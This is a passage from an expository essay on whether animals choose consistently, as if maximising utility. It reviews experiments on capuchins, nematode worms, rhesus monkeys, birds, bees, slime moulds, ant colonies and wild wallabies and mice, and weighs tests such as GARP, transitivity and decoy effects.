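The index measures waste. A score of 0.875 means that a single utility function can account for the choices if we allow the chooser to have wasted up to an eighth of its budget. A consistent chooser scores 1. The lowest possible score on these two budgets is 0.5, for a chooser that spends all its coins on oranges when oranges are expensive and all its coins on apples when apples are expensive. The index can be lenient, because removing one link breaks a cycle. If the chooser makes a large mistake one day and a small one the next, its score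 depends on the small one.

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would earn it. On these two budgets, a chooser contradicts itself only if it spends more than two-thirds of its coins on the more expensive fruit on both days. If it picked the share at random each day, its chance of contradicting itself would be 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so it would pass eight times out of nine. A chooser that ignored prices and always spent half its coins on each fruit would pass every time. It would buy 2 oranges and 4 apples on day 1 and 4 oranges and 2 apples on day 2, and it could not afford either bundle at the other day's prices.

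Researchers therefore compare an index with the scores that random behaviour would produce. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) does this for people by reshuffling each person's spending shares across their budgets. It counts someone as an approximate utility maximiser if their real choices score higher than nearly all of the reshuffled ones. About 77% of participants qualified in a laboratory experiment, but only 23% did in their supermarket shopping records. Those who qualified in the laboratory were not significantly more likely to qualify in the supermarket. So even in people, consistency on a laboratory task is poor evidence of consistency elsewhere.

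### Capuchins with tokens

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006), capuchin monkeys learned to trade small aluminium discs for food. Each monkey had 12 discs to spend in a session. In each trial, two experimenters stood on opposite sides of a testing chamber, one offering apple and the other gelatin or grapes, and the monkey handed a disc to one of them.

Once a monkey's choices had settled, the experimenters halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per disc. They also cut the monkey's budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that it could still afford roughly what it had been buying, but little more. A consistent monkey must then eat at least as much apple as before, because any bundle with less apple that it can now afford was also affordable at the old prices, when it chose something else.

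| Monkey | Share of discs spent on apple, before and after | Pieces of apple per session, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FL | 47% and 69% | 5.6 and 13.8 |
| NN | 42% and 64% | 5.0 and 12.8 |
| AG | 51% and 50% | 6.1 and 9.0 |

All three monkeys satisfied GARP, but a monkey that chose an experimenter by tossing a coin would also have passed. It would have spent half its discs on apple throughout, and eaten 6 pieces before the change and 9 or 10 after it. AG did almost exactly this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that AG may have had a utility function maximised by spending a fixed share of the budget on each food, or may have ignored prices. Because the experimenters swapped sides after every trial, a monkey that always went to the same side would also have split its discs evenly.

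FL and NN shifted their spending towards apple when it became cheaper, and the change was too large to attribute to chance. This shows that they responded to the price, unlike an agent choosing at random, but one price change gives even these two few opportunities to choose inconsistently. Rats and pigeons had passed a similar test in 1975, when John Kagel and colleagues gave them a limited number of lever presses to divide between different rewards. The capuchins' choices fit the textbook model of a consumer less well when the experimenters later offered them gambles.

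### Worms that pay for food by swallowing

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, ran a test with more budgets on a much simpler animal. *C. elegans* is a microscopic, bacteria-eating worm with 302 nerve cells. The researchers offered the worms two species of bacteria, a high-quality food on which worms grow quickly and a medium-quality food on which they grow somewhat more slowly.

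A tiny chip held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, each carrying one of the foods. The worm could still swing its head from one stream to the other. It swallows by contracting its throat, and each contraction, or pump, takes in about the same volume of liquid. Electrodes in the chip recorded the pumps for 12 minutes.

Pumps served as the worm's money, and the price of a food was the number of pumps needed to swallow a given amount of it. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream halves that price. Suppose the high-quality food has a density of 1 and the medium-quality food a density of 3. A worm that makes 60% of its pumps in the high-quality stream and 40% in the medium-quality stream consumes 0.6 units of high-quality food and 1.2 units of medium-quality food. The ends of its budget line are the amounts it would have consumed by making all its pumps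 in one stream, which are 1 unit of high-quality food or 3 units of medium-quality food.

Katzen and colleagues tested worms on seven such budgets. Some of the worms had been trained by spending the previous day on a plate with both foods. The trained worms had a stronger preference for the high-quality food, but both groups made most of their pumps in the other stream when the high-quality food was dilute enough. The average choices of each group did not violate GARP. To check that this was not due to sampling error, the researchers generated 100 million artificial data sets with the same averages and margins of error, and found no violations in those either.

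The test was still easy to pass. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have avoided any violation on the seven budgets 87% of the time. They therefore turned to a set of 11 budgets from research on people, which worms choosing at random would pass only 6% of the time. They predicted the worms' choices on these budgets from a curve fitted to the original data, without running the experiment, and estimated at least a 98% chance that the choices would be consistent.

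That prediction follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve. As the high-quality food became cheaper relative to the other, the worms spent a larger share of their pumps on it. Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two goods, a chooser cannot violate GARP if its spending share on a good never falls when that good becomes relatively cheaper. The inconsistent fruit buyer broke this rule by spending 6 of its 8 coins on oranges when they were expensive and only 2 when they were cheap. The worm can follow the rule with a very simple mechanism. It pumps at nearly the same rate in both foods, so its consumption depends on how long its head stays in each stream, and it only has to bend its head further towards the side that smells better.

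Each worm faced only one budget, because by a second session it might have been full or its tastes might have changed. This meant that no individual worm's choices could be tested for consistency. The researchers pooled 203 worms and tested whether the average choices across budgets satisfied GARP. The result shows that a worm population's demand for the two foods behaves like that of a single utility maximiser, but not that any individual worm has a utility function. A worm that followed the average curve would, however, choose as if it had one.

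A referee of an early draft by Katzen and colleagues suggested that the worms might not have been trading off two foods at all. If the high-quality bacteria released more of some attractive odour, a worm could head for the stronger smell and produce the same data. The referee also objected that the worms had no fixed budget, since they could pump as much or as little as they liked. In the published paper, Katzen and colleagues reply that the two species of bacteria give off different mixtures of chemicals, and that worms can tell them apart, because worms raised on one species eat the other more slowly at first. On the budget, they argue that any pump a worm makes in one stream is unavailable for the other, whether or not the worm knows it. This seems right as far as the share of pumps goes. The odour objection matters less for whether worms act as if they maximise utility than for how they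 do it, and the referee accepted that following one smell would also produce consistent choices.

The average choices fit a utility function that economists often use for people:

U = (βH^ρ + (1 − β)M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here H and M are the amounts of high- and medium-quality food, β is the weight on the high-quality food, and ρ reflects how readily one food can replace the other. Training raised both β and ρ. But the worms do not seem to have been maximising growth. They grow only about 16% faster on the better food, so a worm maximising growth would have fed only from the denser stream on every unequal budget in the experiment. The worms instead fed from both. They may benefit from variety or from monitoring both streams, or they may have been unable to hold their heads still. GARP can show that choices fit some utility function, but not why the function has that shape.

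### When only the average is consistent

Researchers often use averages even when each animal faces every budget. They can't explain the task to a capuchin, and any single choice may be a mistake or due to distraction, so they usually repeat each budget many times and test the average bundle. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2019) point out in *Revealed statistical consumer theory* that ordinary revealed preference theory doesn't justify this practice, and they distinguish it from assuming that an animal maximises a utility function each time it chooses.

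Tests should distinguish three hypotheses. Under *deterministic maximisation*, the animal has one utility function and every choice maximises it. Under *random utility*, the animal draws a utility function from a fixed distribution for each choice and maximises it, as if its mood varied. Under *average-choice rationality*, individual choices may be erratic, but the average bundles satisfy GARP.

An animal can satisfy the last without satisfying either of the others. Suppose it faces the two fruit budgets on many days, and chooses like this:

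| | Orange 2, apple 1 | Orange 1, apple 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two days in three | 3 oranges, 2 apples | 2 oranges, 3 apples |
| One day in three | 8 apples | 8 oranges |
| Average | 2 oranges, 4 apples | 4 oranges, 2 apples |

The average bundles are consistent, because each would have cost 10 coins at the other prices. But no single utility function fits the daily choices, since on most days the animal picks the two bundles that contradict each other. Changing moods cannot explain the daily choices either. No single mood can lead to both 3 oranges and 2 apples at the first prices and 2 oranges and 3 apples at the second. The animal would therefore need two different kinds of mood, each for two-thirds of the time, and these shares add up to more than one.

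Averaging can also make consistent choices look inconsistent. Suppose that before anything else, an animal wants four oranges half the time and four apples the other half. When oranges cost 2 and apples 1, it buys either 4 oranges and no apples or 2 oranges and 4 apples, an average of 3 oranges and 2 apples. When the prices are swapped, it buys either 4 oranges and 2 apples or 4 apples and no oranges, an average of 2 oranges and 3 apples. These averages are the inconsistent pair from the start of this section, even though the animal maximises a sensible utility function every time.

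Allen and colleagues show that a test of averages suits an animal that cares about its average diet, such as one that needs a certain mixture of nutrients over a week but can eat them in any order. It also suits an animal that chooses how often to take each bundle but leaves to chance which one it takes on each occasion. So a test of averages is not a weaker version of a test of individual choices.

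Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2022), in *Making sense of monkey business*, applied all three tests to the capuchin data of Chen and colleagues. They rejected deterministic maximisation and random utility for most of the monkeys, but could not reject average-choice rationality. In a working paper of the same title, Dziewulski, Allen and Rehbeck (2021) could not reject random utility on the same data, so its later rejection seems to depend on the details of the statistics. The failure to reject average-choice rationality is weak support for it, because a monkey choosing at random would also pass that test.

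The capuchin result therefore supports a narrower claim than "capuchins maximise utility". A monkey's average purchases moved with prices in the right direction, but its purchases from session to session did not fit a fixed scale of value. For most of the monkeys, they did not fit a randomly varying scale either. A utility function could help predict how much apple a capuchin would eat in a month, but it would not be enough to predict the next trade.

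### Rhesus monkeys and the exchange rate between juices

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) tested two rhesus monkeys far more intensively in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*. The monkeys worked most days for several months, so the researchers could analyse each one separately. A touchscreen showed two bundles, each containing specific amounts of two drinks, such as blackcurrant juice and grape juice. The monkey touched one bundle and received both drinks in it.

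The researchers kept one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. Suppose the fixed bundle holds 0.6 ml of blackcurrant and no grape. If the monkey is indifferent between that and 0.4 ml of blackcurrant with 0.1 ml of grape, it will give up 0.2 ml of blackcurrant to gain 0.1 ml of grape. One of the monkeys traded at about this rate. Repeating the procedure gave a series of bundles that the monkey liked equally, which form an *indifference curve*. The team measured 660 such points, using bundles of various drinks, and fitted 53 curves to them.

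If a monkey's utility rises with the amount of each drink, two of its indifference curves can never cross. If they did, the monkey would be indifferent between all the bundles on both curves, even though some bundle on one curve would contain more of both drinks than some bundle on the other. None of the monkeys' curves crossed. The changes in the curves' shape also made sense. After a monkey had drunk a lot of grape juice, it would give up less blackcurrant for more grape juice. When a bundle contained more lemon juice, yoghurt or salt water, the monkey wanted extra blackcurrant as compensation.

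The researchers also fitted a family of curves to part of the data, then measured 228 further points of indifference. The curves' predictions were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.04 ml, which is about the precision of the measurements. This is better evidence for a utility function than passing a test that many other patterns would pass, because the predictions could have been wrong by much more.

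Pastor-Bernier and colleagues then tested transitivity directly. In 41 of the tests, the better bundle contained more of both drinks, so a monkey needed only to prefer more to less. The monkeys violated transitivity in at most 6.25% of these trials. In six other tests, the better bundle contained more of one drink and less of the other, and the violation rate reached 13%. In five of those six, the rate was no higher than the rate at which the monkeys chose against the simple preferences used to make the prediction. A third set of 106 tests produced violations in 0.4% to 8.5% of trials, and indices modelled on Afriat's ranged from 0.83 to 1.

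The experiment also tested choices among three bundles instead of two. When all three lay on the same indifference curve, the monkeys chose each about a third of the time, as expected from the curves. When one bundle was clearly better than the other two, it stayed the favourite whether the monkeys saw two bundles or three. This second comparison was a fairly easy test, because an extra option is most likely to change an animal's choice when the others are nearly tied.

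The monkeys did not take the better bundle every time. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues say they tested a theory in which an animal chooses the better option more often than the worse one. By that standard, these two monkeys come closer to having a utility function than the capuchins or the worms, because the evidence covers thousands of choices by the same individuals. However, the monkeys were highly trained and knew the drinks and the range of amounts well.

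### Pooling and tests of transitivity

Most animal experiments use no budgets at all. They offer the options in pairs and look for cycles. The results can mislead in a similar way, and the simplest example involves three birds with perfectly transitive preferences:

| | Likes best | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | worms | beetles | berries |
| Bird 2 | beetles | berries | worms |
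| Bird 3 | berries | worms | beetles |

An experimenter who pools their choices will find a two-thirds majority for worms over beetles, beetles over berries and berries over worms. The group has cyclic preferences although none of its members does, as with the three-person board that votes by majority.

The same thing can happen with a single bird if it switches among these rankings from day to day. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that a chooser's majority preferences form no cycle. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that violating this condition does not show that the chooser ever had intransitive preferences, because its ranking may have been transitive at every moment but changed over time.

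They proposed testing for that directly. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If a chooser moves between transitive rankings, the three choice probabilities can therefore add up to no more than 2:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The three birds reach this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2. A bird that chose in the direction of the cycle on 80% of trials for each pair would score 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined more than 20 studies that had reported intransitive choices by people or animals, and found that the data from many of them were compatible with transitive preferences. Some reported violations may therefore be artefacts of how researchers defined and pooled choices.

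Pooling choices across animals can also hide cycles. Suppose one bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a second has the opposite cycle, and a third ranks them A, B, C. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so the pooled preferences are transitive even though two of the three birds have intransitive preferences.

Devin Arbuthnott and colleagues, in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), presented male fruit flies with pairs of females from ten inbred strains. The males' choices put all ten strains in a single order. If a coin toss had decided each of the 45 possible pairs, the chance of an order without cycles would have been about one in ten million. Higher-ranked females also tended to give the males more offspring, so the ranking seems to track fitness, unlike with the worms. But the ranking combines the choices of many males, so it is better evidence that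 they share a standard than that each male is consistent. Katzen and colleagues add that choices between pairs involve no amounts, so they cannot show how a fly would trade quality against quantity.

Tiago Monteiro, Marco Vasconcelos and Alex Kacelnik tested starlings on transitivity and the effect of extra options in *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward* (2013). The birds learned about five options with different waits for food in one experiment, and six with different probabilities of food in another. They then chose repeatedly from sets of two and three options. Their choices met strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter of the two conditions for animals that split their choices, and a third option did not significantly change their preference between the other two.

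Both experiments varied one feature at a time. If options differ only in delay, a bird that dislikes waiting can rank them by delay, and it has little reason to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. By contrast, the hummingbirds whose preferences changed when a third flower appeared had to weigh the nectar's concentration against its volume.

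## Experiments in which choices break the axioms

Unlike Monteiro's team, experimenters who look for inconsistent choices usually offer options that differ in two ways, so the animal must give up some of one good thing to get more of another. They have found inconsistencies in monkeys, birds, bees, a worm with 302 nerve cells and a slime mould, which has no nerve cells. The experiments differ in which axiom the choices broke and in how well the researchers could rule out other explanations.

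### Rhesus monkeys choosing between gambles

Pastor-Bernier's two rhesus monkeys, which came close to having a utility function, always knew exactly what they would get to drink. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) instead had three rhesus monkeys choose between gambles, to test whether the monkeys satisfied independence. Under this axiom, a preference between two gambles does not depend on an outcome that both share.

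Every gamble could yield nothing, 0.25 ml of juice or 0.5 ml. Horizontal bars on a screen stood for the possible amounts, with longer bars for likelier ones, and the monkey moved a joystick towards the gamble it wanted. Each monkey had more than 10,000 practice trials. The gambles below are made up, but they follow the design of the experiment:

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of 0.25 ml | Chance of 0.5 ml |
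|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A and B share a 60% chance of 0.25 ml. Replacing that shared part with a 60% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Suppose the utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml are 0, u and 1. A's expected utility then exceeds B's by 0.4u − 0.2, and C's exceeds D's by the same amount. An expected utility maximiser that prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. A maximiser that sometimes makes mistakes should still choose A over B exactly as often as C over D if its chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in expected utility.

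Each monkey took 18 of these tests, called common-consequence tests, and 18 common-ratio tests, in which the researchers multiplied the chances of winning in both gambles by the same fraction. A monkey's majority preference reversed significantly in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%), and 8 of those were from one monkey. But the share of trials on which a monkey chose the safer gamble changed significantly in 50 tests (46%).

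Not all of those 50 count against the axiom. Lower chances of winning bring two gambles closer together in expected utility, so in a common-ratio test an error-prone maximiser would also move towards choosing each gamble half the time. The common-consequence tests don't have this problem, and the monkeys' choices shifted significantly in 22 of the 54. In the test with the largest shift for each monkey, the three animals chose the safer gamble about 51, 33 and 25 percentage points more often from the second pair than from the first.

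In most of the shifts, the monkeys were more willing to take a risk when the alternative was a certain 0.25 ml than when both options were risky. The economist Maurice Allais made the opposite pattern famous in 1953, when he described people who choose a certain reward over a gamble but then prefer the riskier of two gambles. Later studies of people have found both patterns.

Random error would not produce shifts that depend so regularly on the probabilities. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues could predict the direction of the shift from the probabilities alone in 72% of the common-consequence tests. Their best model of the monkeys' choices was cumulative prospect theory, in which the chooser distorts probabilities before weighing outcomes by them, for instance by treating a 20% chance as if it were 30%. That model still gives every gamble a single number, so although the monkeys did not maximise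 expected utility, they may well have had a stable ranking of the gambles, which is all that a utility function in the broader sense requires.

The low rate of outright reversals may be partly due to practice, since these monkeys made tens of thousands of choices over several months and saw the same gambles more often than all but a few wild animals would.

### Bees and jays with intransitive preferences

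A cycle of preferences is more serious than a violation of independence, because no ranking can represent it. Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports such cycles in bees that chose between pairs of artificial flowers. The flowers differed in two attributes, and a bee could not get the best of both.

Shafir contrasted two ways an animal might choose. Under *absolute evaluation*, it gives each option a value that does not depend on the other options, then takes the option with the highest value. Under *comparative evaluation*, it compares the options directly, perhaps one attribute at a time. Twelve of the bees made choices that fitted both accounts, so the evidence for comparative evaluation comes from the remaining bees.

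Comparing options can easily produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a bird ignores a difference of one piece of food and takes the nearer meal, but takes the larger meal when the difference is two pieces. If one piece is close by, two are further off and three are further still, the bird will prefer one piece to two and two to three, but three to one.

In *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Waite (2001) offered gray jays, North American birds that store food, pairs of options that varied in the size of the food reward and in how far into a tube the bird had to go for it. The jays preferred *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but did not prefer *a* to *c*. Waite concluded that *a* was worth less to a jay when the alternative was *c* than when it was *b*. He did not treat this intransitivity as proof of a mistake, because he also modelled conditions under which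 a well-adapted bird could have such preferences.

In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) added a third option to a choice between two. This changed the relative preference between the original two in both honeybees and gray jays. The researchers took this as evidence against the view that evolution should have made animals immune to the decoy effects psychologists had found in people.

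Bateson (2002) found a milder effect in starlings. The birds chose between a constant, a moderately variable and a highly variable number of food pellets, with the options presented first in pairs and then all together. They broke neither transitivity nor regularity. But they preferred their favourite option to their second choice more strongly when the third was present, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. Perceptual error alone could explain this.

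Bateson (2002) describes an experiment by Andrew Hurly and a colleague in which hummingbirds chose between artificial flowers. The birds chose the flower with the steadier supply of nectar when offered two, but preferred the one with an intermediate amount of variation when offered three. All four birds that faced both menus chose this intermediate flower more often when there were three options than when there were two, which violates regularity.

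### A smell that changes the value of other smells

The worm *C. elegans* satisfied GARP on average in Katzen's experiment with two foods. But in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) found that it can also be made to violate transitivity, IIA and regularity, and traced these violations to particular nerve cells.

The researchers placed 100 to 200 worms in the centre of a dish with attractive chemicals near its edge. A drug at each source paralysed the worms that reached it, so the team could count how many had gone to each after an hour. They used various doses of seven chemicals, including some given off by the bacteria that worms eat. They tested 378 pairs of options on more than 5,000 dishes.

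Most of the results fitted a simple ranking. In over 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly when it was alone in the dish. To look for cycles, the researchers examined every set of three options and kept those with results clear enough to classify. Of the 243 such sets with three different chemicals, only 3% were fully cyclic.

One of the cycles persisted when the team adjusted the doses and repeated the experiment. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooling worms with different rankings could have produced this cycle, so Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Worms with a settled ranking of their own should have chosen trimethylthiazole again, but most went to diacetyl.

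The same chemicals produced a decoy effect, in which an unpopular third option reversed the worms' preference between the other two. When the third option was plain buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. Only about 10% of worms chose trimethylthiazole when it replaced the buffer, but about twice as many now went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol. Diacetyl's share rose from roughly a third to more than half.

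To find out why, the researchers filled the air of a dish with one chemical and offered the worms another. A moderate background of diacetyl made the worms avoid trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. This asymmetry matters because the worms' preference between the two smells would stay the same if each weakened the other's appeal equally.

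The team then recorded the activity of the worms' chemical-sensing neurons and tested mutants in which particular neurons or receptors did not work. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. Trimethylthiazole excites a pair of neurons called AWA, which draw the worm towards it. Other neurons weakly push the worm away, but AWA usually wins.
2. Diacetyl acts on the same AWA neurons through a different receptor.
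3. When diacetyl is already in the air, AWA responds less to trimethylthiazole.
4. The weak repulsion from the other neurons then prevails, and the worm turns away.

Tests on mutant worms support each step. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl in the air. Worms that lacked the diacetyl receptor liked trimethylthiazole whether or not diacetyl was present.

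The decoy effect seems to have a similar cause. Trimethylthiazole reduces the attractiveness of isoamyl alcohol but not of diacetyl, so adding it to the dish shifts worms from isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl. Violations of transitivity were also more common in sets of smells only than in sets that included a salt, which worms detect largely with other neurons.

This is unusually good evidence that, for one kind of animal, the value of an option depends on the context in which it is offered. Counting choices alone could not have shown whether what attracted the worm had changed or its ranking varied at random. However, Iwanir and colleagues acknowledge that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the places where worms live. A worm approaching rotting fruit may rarely meet the combination that confuses it.

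### A slime mould with a decoy

In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman looked for inconsistent choices in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. It has no neurons, so interference between smells in a neuron could not explain any inconsistency. A slime mould searches for food by spreading across a surface, and bright light damages it, so they could test how it traded off food against danger.

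National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes Latty and Beekman's main comparison. Slime moulds first chose between a food source with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal under a bright light, and they moved to each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third source, also in the dark but with only 1% oatmeal, which made it plainly worse than the 3% source. The slime moulds had little interest in the new source, but about 80% of them now went to the 3% source and about 20% to the 5% source.

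The 3% source's share of choices rose by about 30 percentage points when a worse version of it was added, so the slime moulds violated both IIA and regularity. Their preferences were transitive when Latty and Beekman offered the foods in pairs, so an experimenter who tested only pairs would have concluded that the slime moulds had a utility function.

Latty and Beekman also compared well-fed slime moulds with starved ones, and Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that the decoy effect appeared in the starved group. Hunger can itself make choices inconsistent, as a later starling experiment that controlled for it showed, but it cannot explain why choices differ between two menus if the animals facing them were equally hungry.

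Even without a decoy, the trade-off slime moulds make between food and safety seems to vary between experiments. Reid describes an earlier study by Latty and Beekman in which slime moulds took brightly lit food only if it was at least five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. In the decoy experiment, they were indifferent between the two when the lit food was less than twice as concentrated. Differences in the light or in the slime moulds' condition could explain this, but in either case the value of a food depends on more than the food itself.

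### Ant colonies that ignore the decoy

A slime mould is a single cell, but its parts respond to their own surroundings and affect their neighbours, rather like the members of a group. It can therefore be compared to an ant colony, which also makes decisions without a leader.

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies and move to a new nest when they have to. A scout that finds a good site leads a nestmate there, and that ant may then lead another. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they stop leading and start carrying the rest of the colony to it. In 2009 Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered colonies a choice between two nests with different strengths, then added a third that was inferior to one of them. The third nest did not change the colonies' preference between the other two.

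Pratt's explanation is that most ants don't compare nests. Scientist Live's report on the study quotes him as saying that irrational errors "are more likely to arise when individuals make direct comparisons among options". An ant that has seen only one nest must judge it on its own merits, so a decoy elsewhere cannot affect its judgement. The colony compares the nests by gathering more ants at one than at another. Scientific American reported the finding under the headline *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*.

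Takao Sasaki and Pratt tested the explanation further in 2011 by making single ants choose a nest alone. A lone ant has to visit every nest itself, and lone ants did fall for the decoy. So colonies are consistent although single ants are not, which is the reverse of the board that votes by majority.

### How positive feedback makes a group inconsistent

A leaderless group can still become inconsistent merely because its members follow one another, as Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) showed in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*. Their model covers any group with *positive feedback*, in which commitment to an option attracts more commitment to it. In an ant colony, commitment might be the number of ants at a nest, and in a slime mould, the thickness of the tubes that lead to a food source.

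Uncommitted individuals choose an option at a steady rate. They are more likely to choose one that already has support, and this tendency is strong enough that a small lead in numbers brings a larger lead in new recruits. Meanwhile, a fixed fraction of those already committed leave. For options of equal quality, the change in the number committed to option *i* is

change in xᵢ per minute = φ(k + xᵢ)² / [(k + x₁)² + (k + x₂)² + …] − νxᵢ

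Here xᵢ is the number already committed to the option, φ is the number of new decisions per minute, and ν is the fraction that leaves per minute. The constant k gives even an empty option some chance of attracting a recruit. Squaring increases the advantage of a small lead.

Suppose ants make 2.5 new decisions per minute, a tenth of the committed ants leave each minute, and k is 10. Arrivals and departures then balance when 25 ants are committed in all. If two equally good nests have 13 and 12 ants, the first attracts 23² / (23² + 22²), or 52.2%, of the new recruits. That is 1.306 ants per minute, slightly more than the 1.3 that leave, so its lead grows until it has 20 ants and the other nest has 5. The larger nest then gains and loses 2 ants per minute.

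If a third nest of the same quality is added and the nests have 9, 8 and 8 ants, the leading nest attracts 19² / (19² + 18² + 18²), or 35.8%, of the recruits. That is 0.894 ants per minute, slightly fewer than the 0.9 that leave, so its lead shrinks and the ants spread evenly. Adding the third nest has reduced the ratio between the most popular nest and the next from 4:1 to 1:1, although every ant assesses each nest as before.

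An even split gives way to a clear favourite when φ passes a threshold. With these numbers, the even split becomes unstable at 2 decisions per minute for two nests and at 3 for three nests. Nicolis and colleagues found that this threshold rises in proportion to the number of options.

When one option was slightly better than the rest, weak feedback left the group divided. With three options, only 36% of the group settled on the best one and 32% on each of the others. Stronger feedback could bring 96% of the group to the best option, but it could also commit the group to a worse option that happened to attract the first few recruits. On average, the group chose best when the strength of its feedback was close to the threshold.

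Since the threshold depends on the number of options, no single strength of feedback suits every menu. A group whose feedback suits four options may commit too quickly when there are only two, and so choose badly. It could then pick the best option more often from the larger menu, which would violate regularity. This doesn't require the members to compare options or the group to use a poor method. In the model, the strength of feedback that gives the most accurate choices also gives faster choices than any weaker strength.

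Nicolis and colleagues suggest that this is why slime moulds are inconsistent and *Temnothorax* colonies are not. A slime mould's tubes thicken quickly once food begins to flow, so its feedback is strong. Ants that lead nestmates one at a time recruit only in proportion to their numbers, which removes the squares from the formula. The nest with 13 ants would then gain 1.28 ants per minute and lose 1.3, so a small lead would not tend to grow.

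This explanation may be incomplete for two reasons. First, in Reid's maze experiments, ant colonies seemed to rely more on positive feedback than slime moulds did, which made the colonies quicker to settle on a good route but slower to adapt when the maze changed. So the strength of feedback may depend on the task and on the kind of ant. Second, the model gives each option only a single quality. It can explain why adding an option changes the outcome, but not why adding a poor food in the dark makes slime moulds choose the better food in the dark more often and the food in the light less often. For that to happen, something in the slime mould must respond to the similarity between the two foods in the dark.

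### Decoys that an animal can smell but not eat

Nearly all the animals described so far chose in laboratories or from artificial flowers. Two 2026 studies tested wild animals outdoors with *phantom decoys*, attractive options that the chooser can detect but not take. A phantom decoy tests IIA more cleanly than an inferior option in one respect, because the animal cannot choose the phantom even by mistake.

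Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, tested free-ranging swamp wallabies in an Australian national park with pastes made from ground hay, rabbit pellets and sugar. One paste was sweeter, and another had more nitrogen, a nutrient plant-eaters often lack. In preliminary trials the wallabies showed no significant preference between the two. The decoy, a third paste, was as sweet as the second but had 2.8 times as much nitrogen, and the wallabies preferred it to either.

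The researchers set out food at 45 places in the forest and filmed the animals that came. For two days the wallabies could eat all the food and learn which smell went with which food. On the third day, a mesh lid covered the decoy at some places, so the animals could smell it but not eat it. At the other places, the decoy was either missing throughout or still available. The main results come from 110 visits.

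With the decoy under its lid, more wallabies chose the sweet paste, which was less similar to it. But across the whole group, the preference between the two pastes did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Jarvis and colleagues argue that shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so they also compared the choices made at each place with and without the decoy. The choice was more likely to change with the decoy present at places where a wallaby had eaten the nitrogen-rich paste without it than at places where one had eaten the sweet paste (P = 0.044).

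Two problems weaken that result. The cameras did not identify individual wallabies, so the researchers had to assume that the same animal or small group kept returning to each place. Even if that assumption is right, a steady mild preference can produce the same pattern as a decoy. If wallabies took the sweet paste on 60% of visits whatever else was present, 60% of those that first ate the nitrogen-rich paste would switch at the next test, but only 40% of those that first ate the sweet one would.

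The wallabies' choices among all three foods are harder to explain away. They chose the nitrogen-rich decoy on only 8 of 32 visits, less often than either of the other foods, although they preferred it to each of them in paired tests before and after the main experiment. If a food is chosen over each of two others about seven times in ten, the constant-ratio rule predicts that it will be chosen just over half the time when all three are available. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a third food gave the animals too much to process in a forest already full of smells. With so few visits, the decoy may have come last by chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why it wasn't chosen most often.

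Wild house mice responded to phantom decoys by taking more risks. Parker, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, kept about 10 to 12 mice in each of nine large outdoor enclosures. They buried seeds in trays of sand, some under plants and some in the open, where a mouse would feel more exposed to predators. They fixed a steel shaker containing a ball of peanut butter, oats and honey beside some of the trays.

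Each morning the researchers counted the remaining seeds. Seeds become harder to get as a tray empties, so the number left indicates how soon the mice gave up. Without decoys, they gave up sooner in the open, where the odds that a seed would remain were 97% higher than under cover. A decoy roughly halved those odds in an exposed tray but made no difference under cover. If the smell had simply attracted mice, they should have eaten more from the sheltered trays as well.

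Parker and colleagues explain this by arguing that a mouse should leave a tray when its rate of finding food no longer makes up for the effort of digging, the danger, and the food it could be finding elsewhere. They think the smell of peanut butter made the mice expect little better elsewhere, so the mice accepted more danger. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the seeds, not the mice's expectations. The evidence that the response to danger depended on the decoy was also weaker (P = 0.06) when the researchers included enclosures without decoys in the analysis.

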